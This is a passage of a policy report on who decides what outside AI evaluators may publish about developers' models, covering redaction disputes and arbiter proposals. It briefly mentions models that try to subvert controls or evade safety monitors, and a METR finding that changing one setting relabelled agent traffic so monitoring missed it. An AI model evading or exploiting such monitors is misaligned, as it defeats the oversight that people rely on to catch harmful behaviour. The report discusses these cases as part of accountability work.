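# Independent arbiters for disputes over releasing AI evaluation findings

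## Who decides today what an AI evaluator may publish

An AI evaluator is an outside organisation that tests an AI developer's models or examines its safety practices. The developer shows the evaluator confidential material, and in return it usually keeps the right to read the evaluator's report before publication and have sensitive information removed. The two sometimes disagree about what is sensitive. An independent arbiter would be a person or body outside both organisations that decides these disputes or advises on them. AI evaluation currently has no such arbiter, and the developer generally prevails because it controls access to the models and documents.

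In 2025, OpenAI invited METR, a nonprofit that evaluates the most capable models, and others to review how it had tested gpt-oss, a model that anyone could download and modify. To estimate the worst that a malicious user could do with it, OpenAI had trained versions of the model toward dangerous abilities. One of METR's recommendations was that OpenAI give clear criteria for the danger thresholds in its safety policy. METR's write-up described OpenAI's follow-up by citing differences between OpenAI's published paper and an earlier draft. OpenAI regards pre-release drafts as confidential and asked METR to remove the reference. METR (2025) removed it, told readers so in a note, and added that its conclusions had not changed. The loss was small, but readers have one less piece of evidence about whether OpenAI acts on advice, and METR had no neutral body to ask whether a superseded draft deserved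 protection.

### From outside testing to embedded assessment

In the older arrangements, the evaluator works from outside the company. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) lists three kinds of work. Evaluators may run their own tests on early versions of a model, or they may review the company's methods, as METR did with gpt-oss. Specialists in a field such as biology may also try the model on their own problems and report back in surveys.

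In an embedded assessment, the evaluator's staff work inside the developer with access close to an employee's. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and OpenAI both promised such assessments in September 2026. Anthropic started in October with a six-person METR team (Boero, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, 2026). A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo is sending six people for four months to find out whether OpenAI's models try to subvert the controls on them (Apollo Research, *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026). Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, has six weeks to examine OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar behaviour.

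People disagree about whether the OpenAI programme deserves its name. Transluce concedes in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is not comparable to an employee's. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) praises the choice of evaluators but concludes that OpenAI appears to be retreating from its promise. Many safety researchers took a similar view in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

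Someone has to check what leaves a closed system of this kind, even if every evaluator is honest. People who read training records and source code learn facts unrelated to their question, and they may not recognise which ones would be valuable to a competitor. A chart of a model's ability against the computing power used to train it helps in assessing risk, but it also reveals how much computing power the developer used. A transcript of a model evading a safety monitor is the best evidence that the monitor has a flaw, but it also shows attackers where the flaw is. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives both reasons for withholding material: some of it could help malicious actors, and some, such as information about compute and training, is commercially sensitive.

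The developer's employees are usually best placed to spot sensitive details, but they also have the most reason to judge details sensitive, which is why there is interest in an independent arbiter.

Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that publishing an evaluator's conclusion without the evidence loses most of the evaluation's value, though a developer might offer this as a compromise to satisfy everybody. Cotra works at METR but writes in a personal capacity. Cotra gives three reasons. First, there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control, so any verdict rests on hard judgment calls, which readers should be able to make for themselves. Second, rival developers learn safety practice from one another mainly through public documents, since private exchange between competitors is legally and socially awkward. Third,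 outsiders need the evidence to tell whether an evaluator was rigorous or lenient.

Cotra accepts that some redaction is unavoidable. METR's own report on an incident involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face described its methods but left out the prompts and the code. A redaction matters when it is material, meaning that it removes evidence a reader would need to judge the report's conclusions.

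### Grounds for objecting to a finding

The strongest reason to withhold a finding is that publishing it could be dangerous. The finding may describe a way around a safeguard or a technique for extracting harmful knowledge from a model, and publication cannot be undone. In at least one case, though, a developer cited trade secrets more often. In early 2026, Anthropic published a report on the risk that its model Claude Opus 4.6 might commit sabotage, with five passages removed. It labelled four of the removals as intellectual property and one as public safety. Anthropic gave METR the full text, and METR publicly graded the redactions.

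METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) assessed how broad these redactions were, whether the stated reasons held up, whether the redactions fairly balanced the company's interests against the public's, and whether they were material to any of METR's disagreements with the report. METR judged that disclosing any of the five passages would do the company some harm without much improving the public's understanding of the risk. But one passage redacted as "intellectual property" contained none, although it was commercially sensitive, and METR thought Anthropic could release part of another with little downside. So even a careful developer, acting in apparent good faith, can mislabel a passage and redact somewhat more than it needs to. METR could give its opinion on the redactions, but Anthropic made the final decision.

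A developer may have to withhold some information to protect its customers or its legal position. Conversations with a model may contain customers' personal or business data, which the developer has promised to protect. Advice from the company's lawyers is covered by legal privilege, a right to withhold it from an opponent in court, and the company may lose that right if it lets the advice circulate. A developer can easily cite either reason, and an evaluator will find it hard to contest because it seldom knows what the developer has promised to whom.

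A developer may also object that a finding is wrong, and this objection deserves more sympathy than it tends to get. While METR was reviewing the Opus 4.6 report, Anthropic privately answered more than two dozen questions, and the answers led METR to drop one criticism and soften others. In one case Anthropic volunteered that an experiment had methodological faults and had probably overstated the model's ability to carry out hidden tasks. A report published without this kind of exchange will contain avoidable mistakes. But a right to correct errors is hard to separate from a right to argue with conclusions, and a developer whose approval is required for "factual accuracy" has both.

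Companies may also object to the publication date. OpenAI's principles for outside assessors, published in September 2026, include time to fix problems before publication, as Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*. Security researchers have long handled software flaws this way, telling the vendor first and the public once a repair exists. The practice makes sense for a flaw in a safeguard. But a delay protects only the company when no repair can address the finding, such as a conclusion that the company misjudged a risk last spring.

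Developers don't cite embarrassment as a reason for withholding a finding. Apollo's agreement with OpenAI lets OpenAI ask for redactions of confidential information, but "not simply because a finding is unfavorable", in Apollo's words as Mowshowitz quotes them. The clause is welcome but hard to enforce. Nearly everything an embedded evaluator learns is confidential in some sense, so a developer can usually find a respectable reason to object to an unflattering passage. Someone has to judge whether that is the real reason, and that person must be able to see the passage, understand the technology and have no stake in the answer.

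### What an arbiter would and would not do

A neutral mediator can help the two sides agree but cannot impose a result. Mediation may be enough when the dispute is about wording, for example when a range would serve the reader as well as the exact number. It achieves little against a developer that is content to wait, because the passage stays unpublished while talks continue.

A court can impose a result, but it will ordinarily base that result on what the contract permits. If the contract lets the developer remove any non-public information, a judge who follows it will uphold the removal, however useful the passage would have been to the public. Litigation is also slow compared with the pace of model releases, and few evaluators could risk suing a company whose cooperation they need for their work.

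An arbiter can decide whether the public may see a finding without judging whether it is correct, which is an auditor's job. A finding may be too dangerous to publish even if it is true, and evaluators may be able to publish a doubtful one safely if they state the doubts. If the arbiter also ruled on correctness, developers would get a second chance to contest every conclusion they disliked, and the arbiter would need the same expertise as the evaluator. The two questions overlap only when a developer objects that a passage is false.

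### How the terms changed between 2025 and late 2026

A year before the embedded assessments began, OpenAI published excerpts from its contracts with evaluators. Under these contracts, evaluators had to submit any publication to OpenAI for written approval. Confidential information included the outputs of unreleased models, the evaluator's own work product and the terms of the agreement, so an evaluator under such a contract could not freely describe the limits on what it could say. In one excerpt, confidentiality ended after two years, except for trade secrets.

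METR obtained better terms in a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI that ran from February to March 2026. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), the companies could redact the report but, unlike under METR's earlier agreements, could not approve or reject it. They could still leave the pilot without any public notice. This partly has the effect of a veto, because a company can see where the assessment is heading and withdraw without readers ever learning of it.

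In September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" a few days later. But Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026), published on 13 October, cited two people familiar with the private negotiations who said that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. The companies feared that embedded evaluators might carry proprietary information to rivals. The safeguards under discussion included having company employees watch the evaluators work and barring anyone embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. Another source, with knowledge of past dealings, said that what a company considers crucial intellectual property can overlap with what an outsider needs to judge a model's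 risk, which leads to arguments and redactions.

Reuters' sources were anonymous and the talks were still under way, so the account is better evidence of what the companies asked for than of what they got. Two days after the story, Anthropic published a statement saying that it wanted to be publicly accountable but could not share everything, and that evaluators with deep access should therefore publish "evidence and reasoned conclusions" on the public's behalf. Under its October terms, Anthropic cannot veto METR's report but may redact material in categories fixed in advance, and METR is free to say whether it thinks a redaction is justified. Anthropic keeps a separate right to approve reports by new firms. It is also working with the consultancy Accenture, which it pays, as Stanciuc (2026) notes in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*.

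It is less certain how narrow the categories are in practice. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published three weeks later, describes a right to redact "any non-public information".

OpenAI's position is clearest from what its evaluators have published about their agreements. Transluce has editorial control of its report, but OpenAI sees the text in advance and may request redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce may not publish any results on models that OpenAI uses only internally, although it will have access to at least one. The second restriction is more severe because it blocks a whole class of findings without anyone having to argue that a particular one is harmful. It also applies the old contractual rule on unreleased models to a programme whose main attraction is access to those models.

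Apollo also cannot publish information from conversations with OpenAI's employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. There is a fair reason for this, since an engineer's casual remark may be wrong or out of date. But it also means that if OpenAI does nothing, anything Apollo can't establish independently stays unpublished. Apollo may then tell readers that OpenAI declined to attest and explain how this limits its conclusions.

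### Who has the last word

| Arrangement | What the developer controls | What the evaluator may disclose | Last word on a disputed passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's contract excerpts, 2025 | Written approval of any publication | Only what OpenAI approves | OpenAI |
| METR's pilot with four developers, early 2026 | Redactions; silent exit | Whether redacted information was important to its conclusions | The developer concerned |
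| Anthropic and METR, October 2026 | Redactions in set categories | Whether a redaction was justified | Anthropic |
| Anthropic and new firms, October 2026 | Approval of the report | Whatever Anthropic approves | Anthropic |
| OpenAI and Transluce, November 2026 | Redactions; all results on internal-only models | Whether the restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions | OpenAI, in practice |
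| OpenAI and Apollo, November 2026 | Redactions; attestation of what employees said | How redactions and refused attestations limit its conclusions | OpenAI, in practice |

The words "in practice" are there because OpenAI has only a right to *request* redactions, which, read literally, means an evaluator could refuse. Transluce says that if the two sides disagree, the dispute goes to its contact at OpenAI, then to OpenAI's executives and to the Safety and Security Committee, part of the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that oversees the company. Transluce can also approach the Committee directly, and the Committee will receive the unredacted findings.

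This is the nearest thing to an arbiter in any of the current agreements. The Committee is independent of OpenAI's management and can compare the public version with the full one, so an executive who cut a passage to avoid embarrassment would run some risk of discovery. But the Committee is part of OpenAI's governance, and Transluce had no say in who sits on it. The process Transluce describes also has no deadline and gives the Committee no power to order a cut passage restored.

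Since 2025, evaluators have gained the right to object publicly when a developer removes material from their reports. A developer that removes a material passage must now expect the evaluator to tell readers about the gap, which would be unwelcome for a company that has promised editorial independence. This sanction is weakest in the disputes where the most is at stake. Readers learn that something is missing and that the evaluator objected, but they cannot judge whether the objection was justified without seeing the passage.

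Evaluators also have reasons to complain sparingly. Transluce hopes to return to OpenAI in early 2027 for a fuller assessment, but the two have not settled the terms, and OpenAI decides on each request for more access in the meantime. Transluce has at least secured the right to publish what it asked for and what OpenAI declined. Apollo has already said that OpenAI narrowed its pilot, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026), possibly so much that Apollo will be unable to tell whether the models can act against users. An arbiter that could rule only on redactions could not give Apollo more access.

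## A redaction dispute without an arbiter: METR's 2026 assessment of Anthropic

Between August and October 2026, METR investigated how much Anthropic's AI models were speeding up Anthropic's own research. This matters outside the company because models that help build better models could make AI advance too fast for safety work to keep up. METR published its findings on 5 November. Anthropic allowed the conclusions to appear but removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, and there was no arbiter to judge whether the removals were necessary.

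### What METR did and what it concluded

METR put the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff on the assessment, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October, interviewing employees in about fifteen sessions and reviewing internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, which METR used mostly to analyse the data. METR relies on donations (Chan and Huamani, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, Associated Press, 2026), and in August it announced about $71 million in new commitments, according to METR's *Updates*. It therefore did not need Anthropic's money, but it needed Anthropic's permission to get access and will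 need it again for future assessments.

METR concluded that Anthropic is probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. It described the uncertainty as high and said it would not be surprised by a multiple closer to 1.3 or 3. It guessed that AI accounts for most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%.

Readers can check some of this. The published case centres on AECI, Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks into a single score. METR estimates that Anthropic's score has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of doing the analysis gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR got 1.4 when it included models from all developers. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, or that Anthropic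 may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do.

The published numbers are therefore consistent with either almost no acceleration or nearly a tripling. METR's researchers settled on roughly a doubling after seeing considerably more information, much of which is missing from the public report.

### What Anthropic removed

Anthropic had the right to redact anything non-public. METR wrote in the opening summary of its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that it could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic had "redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative" for those conclusions.

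METR also drew up a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. It says that the table and notes elsewhere in the text describe every redaction that was important to its conclusions. Readers can therefore see where evidence is missing, but some of the descriptions are vague because METR found it hard to describe the material clearly without revealing what Anthropic had asked it to remove.

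METR could discuss index scores for models that Anthropic had not released. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at released models could still argue that the pace had not changed, apart from a single jump. Including the unreleased models rules out that interpretation and raises the estimated acceleration to about 1.9, from about 1.7 in an earlier Anthropic document. Anthropic deserves some credit for allowing METR to discuss these scores, since OpenAI forbids Transluce to publish any results on its internal models.

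Anthropic's redactions included METR's analysis of bottlenecks, which are parts of the research that AI cannot speed up much, such as waiting for a long experiment to finish, and that therefore limit overall progress. According to Mowshowitz's summary, METR observed no bottlenecks or strongly diminishing returns that would keep progress from accelerating further. A government would probably want to know above all whether the acceleration will continue, but readers have to trust METR on this question without seeing its analysis.

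Anthropic described its redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". This is easy to believe for much of what METR saw. Anthropic had shown it metrics on the main stages of training, the computing power devoted to each domain, and forecasts for a future model. Knowing how Anthropic divides its computing power would help a rival decide how to divide its own.

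The reason is harder to assess for the bottleneck analysis. If the analysis explains how Anthropic got around an obstacle, a competitor could copy the method. If it only shows that the obstacle never appeared, the details would tell a competitor little beyond METR's published conclusion. An outsider cannot tell which description is closer to the truth.

Anthropic's interests don't settle whether it redacted too much, either. When the report came out, the company was weeks away from selling shares to the public, and during METR's assessment its chief executive had called on the industry to slow down. Anthropic might therefore have wanted to hide evidence that it was speeding up, or it might have wanted investors to see it. It did allow METR to publish an awkward conclusion, which suggests it wasn't using the redactions to bury bad news. But it could still have removed more of the supporting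 evidence than it needed to.

### How METR came to publish redaction statements

METR was already telling readers about removals in 2025. When a reader asked about its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5, Lucas Sato of METR replied in an online comment that OpenAI's review had led METR to remove some details of an "assurance checklist", some longer extracts from the model's reasoning and some context about an interim report. Sato said none of this had affected the conclusions. Later that year, for METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic supplied its drafts in both redacted and unredacted form, so METR could see exactly what would be withheld from the public. By March 2026, METR was publicly assessing Anthropic's redactions.

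The Frontier Risk Report, which METR published in May 2026 after its pilot with four companies, followed a more elaborate procedure. METR wrote a private report for each company, each company approved the non-public information that METR could disclose, and METR then wrote the public report. It sent the companies a draft as a courtesy a week before the planned publication date and made minor edits in response to their comments. METR told readers that the companies had removed nothing important to the report's conclusions, except where the report noted otherwise.

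METR acknowledged that this assurance depended heavily on its own judgment. It mentioned a removal only if it considered the passage highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, and several interesting details that supported its main claims were removed without notice to readers. It set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions, partly because its work depends on good relations with the companies. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that it could not solidly defend and that had little bearing on its main assessment. It also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies.

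METR stands by its conclusions, and no one has shown that these compromises distorted them. But any arbiter could have ruled only on the redactions METR contested. It would never have heard about the ones METR let pass or the claims METR decided not to make.

Companies could also leave the pilot silently, so readers cannot know whether a fifth company began and dropped out. METR said that the pilot was not designed to provide robust accountability and that future assessments should have clearer standards for what companies disclose.

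METR set out a more formal position in the approach to transparency that it published on 14 October and applied to the November assessment. Under this approach, METR may tell readers whether a developer has used its right to redact and whether any finding depended significantly on the redacted information. An evaluator that secures the right to disclose this at the outset does not have to negotiate for it after finding something awkward.

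METR's next review of Anthropic appeared six days later but followed older terms, because METR had taken on the work before Anthropic announced its new programme for evaluators. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* only on the internal version of a risk report that Anthropic had published in August. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, but did neither. Its comments led to minor changes that did not alter METR's conclusions.

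The internal version contained examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public one, which led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. METR still agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. Readers of the review therefore learned that the withheld evidence made the monitoring look weaker, though not why Anthropic had withheld it. Saying whether evidence strengthens or weakens a claim is often the most useful thing an evaluator can do when it cannot show that evidence. The examples may have been embarrassing, but evidence of weak monitoring would also help anyone trying to evade it.

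Anthropic thus had more power over the October review than over the November assessment, yet it redacted nothing from the October review. The most likely explanation is the difference in access. Reviewers who have read a single document have little confidential information to reveal, while a team that has spent eleven weeks with training data and internal forecasts will want to cite a lot of it. If so, material redactions will become more common as evaluators get the deeper access they have been asking for, even if developers behave no worse.

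### What a redaction statement achieves

A redaction statement is the current substitute for an arbiter. It gives a developer a reason to redact less if the developer expects readers to react to the redactions. In November, headlines about the report mentioned the redactions almost as prominently as the acceleration, and within a month a parliamentary committee had asked Anthropic to explain the redactions.

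An evaluator that has read both the public and private versions of a document can also warn readers when a public statement is true but unhelpful. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research by less than a factor of two. Anthropic was less certain in the private version, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). Its central estimate was just below two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but it added that an overall factor above two seemed plausible. From the private figures, METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 on one leading indicator, and it thought "roughly two" was more informative than "less than two".

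The difference is numerically small, but a company's safety policy can depend on such differences. In a companion review published on the same day as the November assessment, METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from its July models were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. The substitute worked fairly well here, because readers learned that the company's private view was less certain than its public one, and roughly by how much.

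It works much less well when readers want to know whether a removal was justified. METR's statement that important evidence was missing would be equally true whether Anthropic had removed only figures that a competitor could use or had also removed a chart to avoid alarming regulators. If METR objected publicly to the chart's removal, readers would have one organisation's word against another's.

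METR's redaction summary quotes Anthropic's reason without endorsing or disputing it. METR may have stayed silent because it thought the removals were reasonable, or because it was keeping to the high bar for objections that it described in May.

Readers also tend to guess at what was redacted. Mowshowitz took METR to be implying that it had a stronger argument than the one it was allowed to publish. He may be right, but METR also wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were significantly uncertain about what to make of it. Someone else who saw the evidence might have been less convinced than METR, or more worried.

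Redaction statements are also less precise when the removed material is more sensitive, which is when they matter most. Sato could list the removals from the GPT-5 report in three lines because none of them was very sensitive. In November, METR struggled to describe some of the missing evidence at all because it was sensitive, which was also why Anthropic wanted it removed.

These cases suggest roughly when an arbiter is needed. The GPT-5 report did not need one, because METR could describe the removals and they did not affect its conclusions. The five redactions METR graded in March were also manageable without one, since METR thought the missing passages would have added little to the public's understanding. In November, the missing evidence was central to the conclusions, and only someone who had seen it could check the reason for removing it. METR had seen it, but METR had also written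 the report and hoped to be invited back. It also has no special knowledge of what would help Anthropic's competitors, and Anthropic's justification depends on that.

METR might not have taken the November redactions to an arbiter, though. Its summary records no objection to any particular removal, and the strongest complaints have come from outsiders. An arbiter that heard only disputes between evaluator and developer might never have received the case.

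### Cotra's case for open evidence, and Anthropic's reply

Six weeks before the November report, Cotra had argued for publishing as much of the evidence as possible. Cotra thinks it is premature to see evaluators as auditors who check companies' claims about themselves, as people often do, when the risk is that humans lose control of AI. In Cotra's view, companies' claims about that risk are too general to verify or disprove, so evaluators should produce their own evidence, as scientists do, and publish it. Readers would still have to trust the evaluator's honesty, but not its judgment.

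Earlier in the year, in May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR agreed with the conclusion, but added that it would probably have disagreed if it had had only the evidence in Anthropic's report. The report relied on a staff survey that had too few respondents and overly coarse questions, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR based its agreement on other evidence, including its own tests of the model. Readers told only the verdict would have thought Anthropic's argument was much better than it was.

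Cotra considers whether companies could exchange evidence privately instead. Some have tried and found it very difficult. A private exchange would also exclude scientists outside the companies. Cotra wants them involved because they would suffer from a catastrophe as much as anyone but gain far less than the companies' employees from moving fast.

The November assessment falls well short of this standard, partly because of its subject. Cotra wants developers to learn from one another's published evidence about safety, while Anthropic wants to keep other developers from learning how to go faster. These aims are compatible in many evaluations, since a company can describe how it monitors its models without explaining how it trains them. But METR was studying the speed of AI research, and the best evidence about what makes research fast is also what a competitor would most like to have. Anthropic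 can also defend secrecy on safety grounds, because helping its rivals accelerate would worsen the problem METR was investigating. The same redaction can protect both the public and the company's market position, so it is very hard for a reader to tell which the company had in mind.

Anthropic's general answer, given in October, is that evaluators with deep access report to the public on what the company will not publish itself. Anthropic describes the aim as closing the gap between what evaluators understand about a company's systems and what the company itself understands. The November assessment succeeded by that measure, since METR saw data that no outsider had seen before. Cotra is worried instead about the gap between the evaluator and everybody else, which deeper access for METR does not close.

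Anthropic has also compared its arrangement to banking, where regulators station examiners inside the largest banks, as Сизов (2026) reports in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*. The comparison is only partly apt. The public can tolerate a bank examiner's secrecy because the examiner works for an authority that can order the bank to change. METR has no such power over Anthropic and can only inform people who might, so a redaction weakens its work more than it would an examiner's.

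Mowshowitz is more pragmatic. He wishes Anthropic had redacted less but accepts the redactions if they were necessary to get the report. This is a serious argument against an arbiter as well as for patience with Anthropic. The company gave METR access voluntarily. Had it known that a third party could overrule its redactions, it might have shown METR less, and an arbiter cannot release evidence that the evaluator never saw. No developer has yet had to make that choice, so we don't know how much less it would have shown.

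### The UK committee's request

A legislature need rely less on a company's goodwill. Mowshowitz endorsed a suggestion by the writer Kelsey Piper that the US Congress subpoena Anthropic. In Britain, the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee began by asking Anthropic for the unredacted report. On 27 November its chair, Liam Byrne, wrote to Pip White, Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, and gave the company a week to hand it over or explain each redaction, according to Faisal (2026), in *UK Parliament Demands Anthropic Hand Over Unredacted METR Safety Report*.

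Anthropic answered on the day of the deadline. In *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, White (2026) said that the company broadly agreed with METR's conclusions but would not provide the full report or the missing information. White's letter did not explain individual redactions, but justified them all on the grounds that the information was highly commercially sensitive and could accelerate other developers. White accepted that removing it "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work", and called this a trade-off that Anthropic continues to assess.

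Anthropic concedes that its redactions have a downside for the public but denies that it is too great. At present, Anthropic alone decides how to weigh that downside against its reasons for redacting. Its agreement with METR's conclusions is somewhat reassuring, but it does not help outsiders test them, because only Anthropic and METR have seen the evidence.

Byrne (2026) replied the same day in a second letter, which acknowledged the case for not publishing commercially sensitive material but argued that Anthropic could still show the report to a parliamentary committee in confidence. Byrne also wrote that Anthropic's reasoning reinforced concerns that AI companies were putting competition ahead of public safety, and asked for a confidential copy by 11 December.

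Byrne's distinction considerably weakens Anthropic's stated reason. Rivals cannot learn from a document they never see, and Anthropic has already shown the evidence to one outside organisation on condition of secrecy. The company could reply that every additional reader makes a leak more likely. Even METR, which routinely handles such material, reported two security incidents in 2026, although it believes the attackers reached nothing sensitive. Anthropic could also doubt whether a committee whose job is public scrutiny would keep trade secrets safe. White's letter made neither argument, because Byrne had not yet asked for a confidential copy.

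If Anthropic agrees, the committee will be able to compare the two versions and ask why it removed particular passages. Its members may still need technical advice to judge whether a figure would help a competitor. If they conclude that Anthropic removed too much but have promised confidentiality, they would be in roughly the same position as METR is now, able to tell the public that they disagree but not to show why.

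## Proposals for a neutral decision-maker in AI evaluation

If Anthropic lets the Commons committee read METR's full report, the committee will become an improvised arbiter, with no agreed test for weighing commercial secrecy against what the public needs to know. During 2026, researchers and evaluators proposed more deliberate procedures for handling disagreements with AI developers, but most of these concern whether a finding is correct or whether the developer will act on it. None appears to create a neutral body to decide what an evaluator may publish.

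### Arbitration in frontier AI auditing

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) describes a system in which private auditors would use confidential information to check developers' claims about safety and security. Its 48 authors, who include staff of METR, Apollo and Transluce, do not all endorse every claim in it. An audited company would have structured opportunities to correct factual errors, but not to exert undue influence on the conclusions. Remaining disagreements would be escalated through a structured process, such as arbitration.

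In arbitration, the two sides agree, usually in their original contract, to accept the decision of a private arbitrator whom they choose or whom a named institution chooses for them. Courts generally enforce the decision. Arbitration can be quicker than a lawsuit, and the hearings are normally confidential, which suits a dispute about secrets. But the contract determines both the arbitrator's authority and the test the arbitrator applies, so an arbitrator would be as constrained as a court under a redaction right as broad as the one Anthropic had in November.

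Brundage and colleagues think that transparency alone cannot produce justified trust in AI companies, because many of the relevant details are legitimately confidential and take an expert to interpret. In their system, auditors and companies can publish summarised or redacted reports, while boards, executives and sometimes regulators receive the full text. Redaction is therefore routine, and a wrong conclusion is much more serious because the conclusion is most of what the public sees. Given this, it makes sense for an auditing proposal to focus more on correctness than on publication.

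A redacted passage is a greater loss for Cotra, who wants outsiders to judge the evidence themselves. People who trust evaluators' judgment will mainly want an arbiter for disputed results, while those who don't will want one for disputed redactions. The November assessment supports Cotra's view more, since METR itself was highly uncertain about its central estimate.

The paper also calls for an "auditor of auditors", a nonprofit modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which supervises the firms that audit companies listed in the United States. The nonprofit could revoke an auditor's accreditation, and a government would approve its standards. It might discipline an auditor that accepted excessive redactions, but that would punish the weaker party and not the developer that insisted on them.

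### The skilled panel and its British model

In *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) discuss licensed expert organizations that would check AI systems against set requirements. They warn that tensions over publishing findings already threaten the independence of embedded evaluations, and describe the bodies that might adjudicate disputes as "nascent". For disputes over findings, they propose a "skilled panel", adapted from the UK financial regulator's skilled person reviews.

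That regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), uses a skilled person when it has doubts about a firm and wants an outside expert to look into them, a power it has under section 166 of the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000. If the FCA suspects that a bank's checks against money laundering are poor, for example, it sends the bank a notice setting out what the review must cover. The bank then hires an expert whom the FCA has approved, or the FCA appoints one itself, usually from a list of accountancy, law and consulting firms that it has vetted.

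The bank pays in both cases, either directly or by reimbursing the FCA through a fee. The expert reports to the FCA, normally after the bank has had a chance to point out factual errors in a draft. The FCA then decides what the bank must do. Although the bank pays, it can't set the questions, hire someone the FCA distrusts or keep the report from the regulator.

The skilled-person model addresses well the worry that whoever pays an expert controls the expert, but it is less suited to resolving a dispute. A skilled person investigates for a regulator and advises without making a ruling, whereas a panel would have to choose between two organisations that have both already investigated.

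The British model also does not settle what the public may see. The FCA does not normally publish skilled persons' reports. It released only a summary of one such report, on how Royal Bank of Scotland had treated struggling business customers, but the House of Commons Treasury Committee published the full report in February 2018.

An AI panel would also need a body to take the FCA's place. Kalkar and colleagues describe a California law, passed in September 2026, under which a state agency will designate verification organisations. The law does not require developers to use one. Such an agency could appoint a panel but would struggle to make a developer cooperate.

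Disputes about correctness are easiest to settle when there is a fixed requirement to test against. Kalkar and colleagues would limit each finding to a defined version of a system used in a defined way, and would record what the evaluators left out. A panel could check whether the evidence supports such a finding. METR's November estimate would be harder to judge because no standard specifies how to measure the speed of research.

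The paper leaves redaction unresolved and lists the protection of proprietary information in reported findings among its subjects for further research.

### Narrow redaction rights without a judge

Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) address publication most directly, in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*. Several of them work at GovAI, an AI governance research organisation. They compare four levels of disclosure: nothing, a statement that a review took place, a summary, and a detailed report with evidence and reasoning. They recommend detailed reports at least every quarter.

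Under the proposed terms, the developer would see the report before publication and have a limited time to point out factual errors. It could also redact sensitive information within narrowly defined limits. The evaluator would keep editorial control and tell readers whether any redaction was material to the conclusions. If the two sides still disagreed, they could publish the disagreement alongside the findings.

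Publishing both positions would be better than publishing only a redaction statement. A developer that had to answer a specific objection in print would find it harder to give the same general reason for every removal. But readers still could not test the answer, and the paper does not assign anyone outside the two organisations to test it for them.

Charnock and colleagues also consider an exit clause, under which a developer could block publication of the findings but would have to disclose the assessment's purpose and dates. This would at least end the kind of silent withdrawal that METR's pilot with four companies allowed. They see the clause as a way to attract reluctant developers, but acknowledge that it would let a developer suppress adverse findings. They also conclude from METR's past work that developers should guarantee not to block publication. A contract can't contain both that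 guarantee and the exit clause, so the clause makes most sense as a concession to a developer that would otherwise refuse any assessment.

Their escalation procedure is instead for raising serious concerns. An evaluator would first go to a senior employee responsible for safety. If that failed, the concern would go to the board or another oversight body, such as OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee or Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. The most serious unresolved cases would eventually go to a government body.

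In March 2026, for example, a METR employee spent three weeks testing the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents. METR found that changing a single setting could relabel an agent's traffic so that the monitoring missed it. If Anthropic had declined to repair the flaw, METR would have wanted to appeal to someone with authority over the company's managers. Whether METR could describe the flaw in public is a separate question. A board could decide both questions, but Charnock and colleagues would have it decide only whether the flaw should be repaired.

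### What evaluators and OpenAI have asked for

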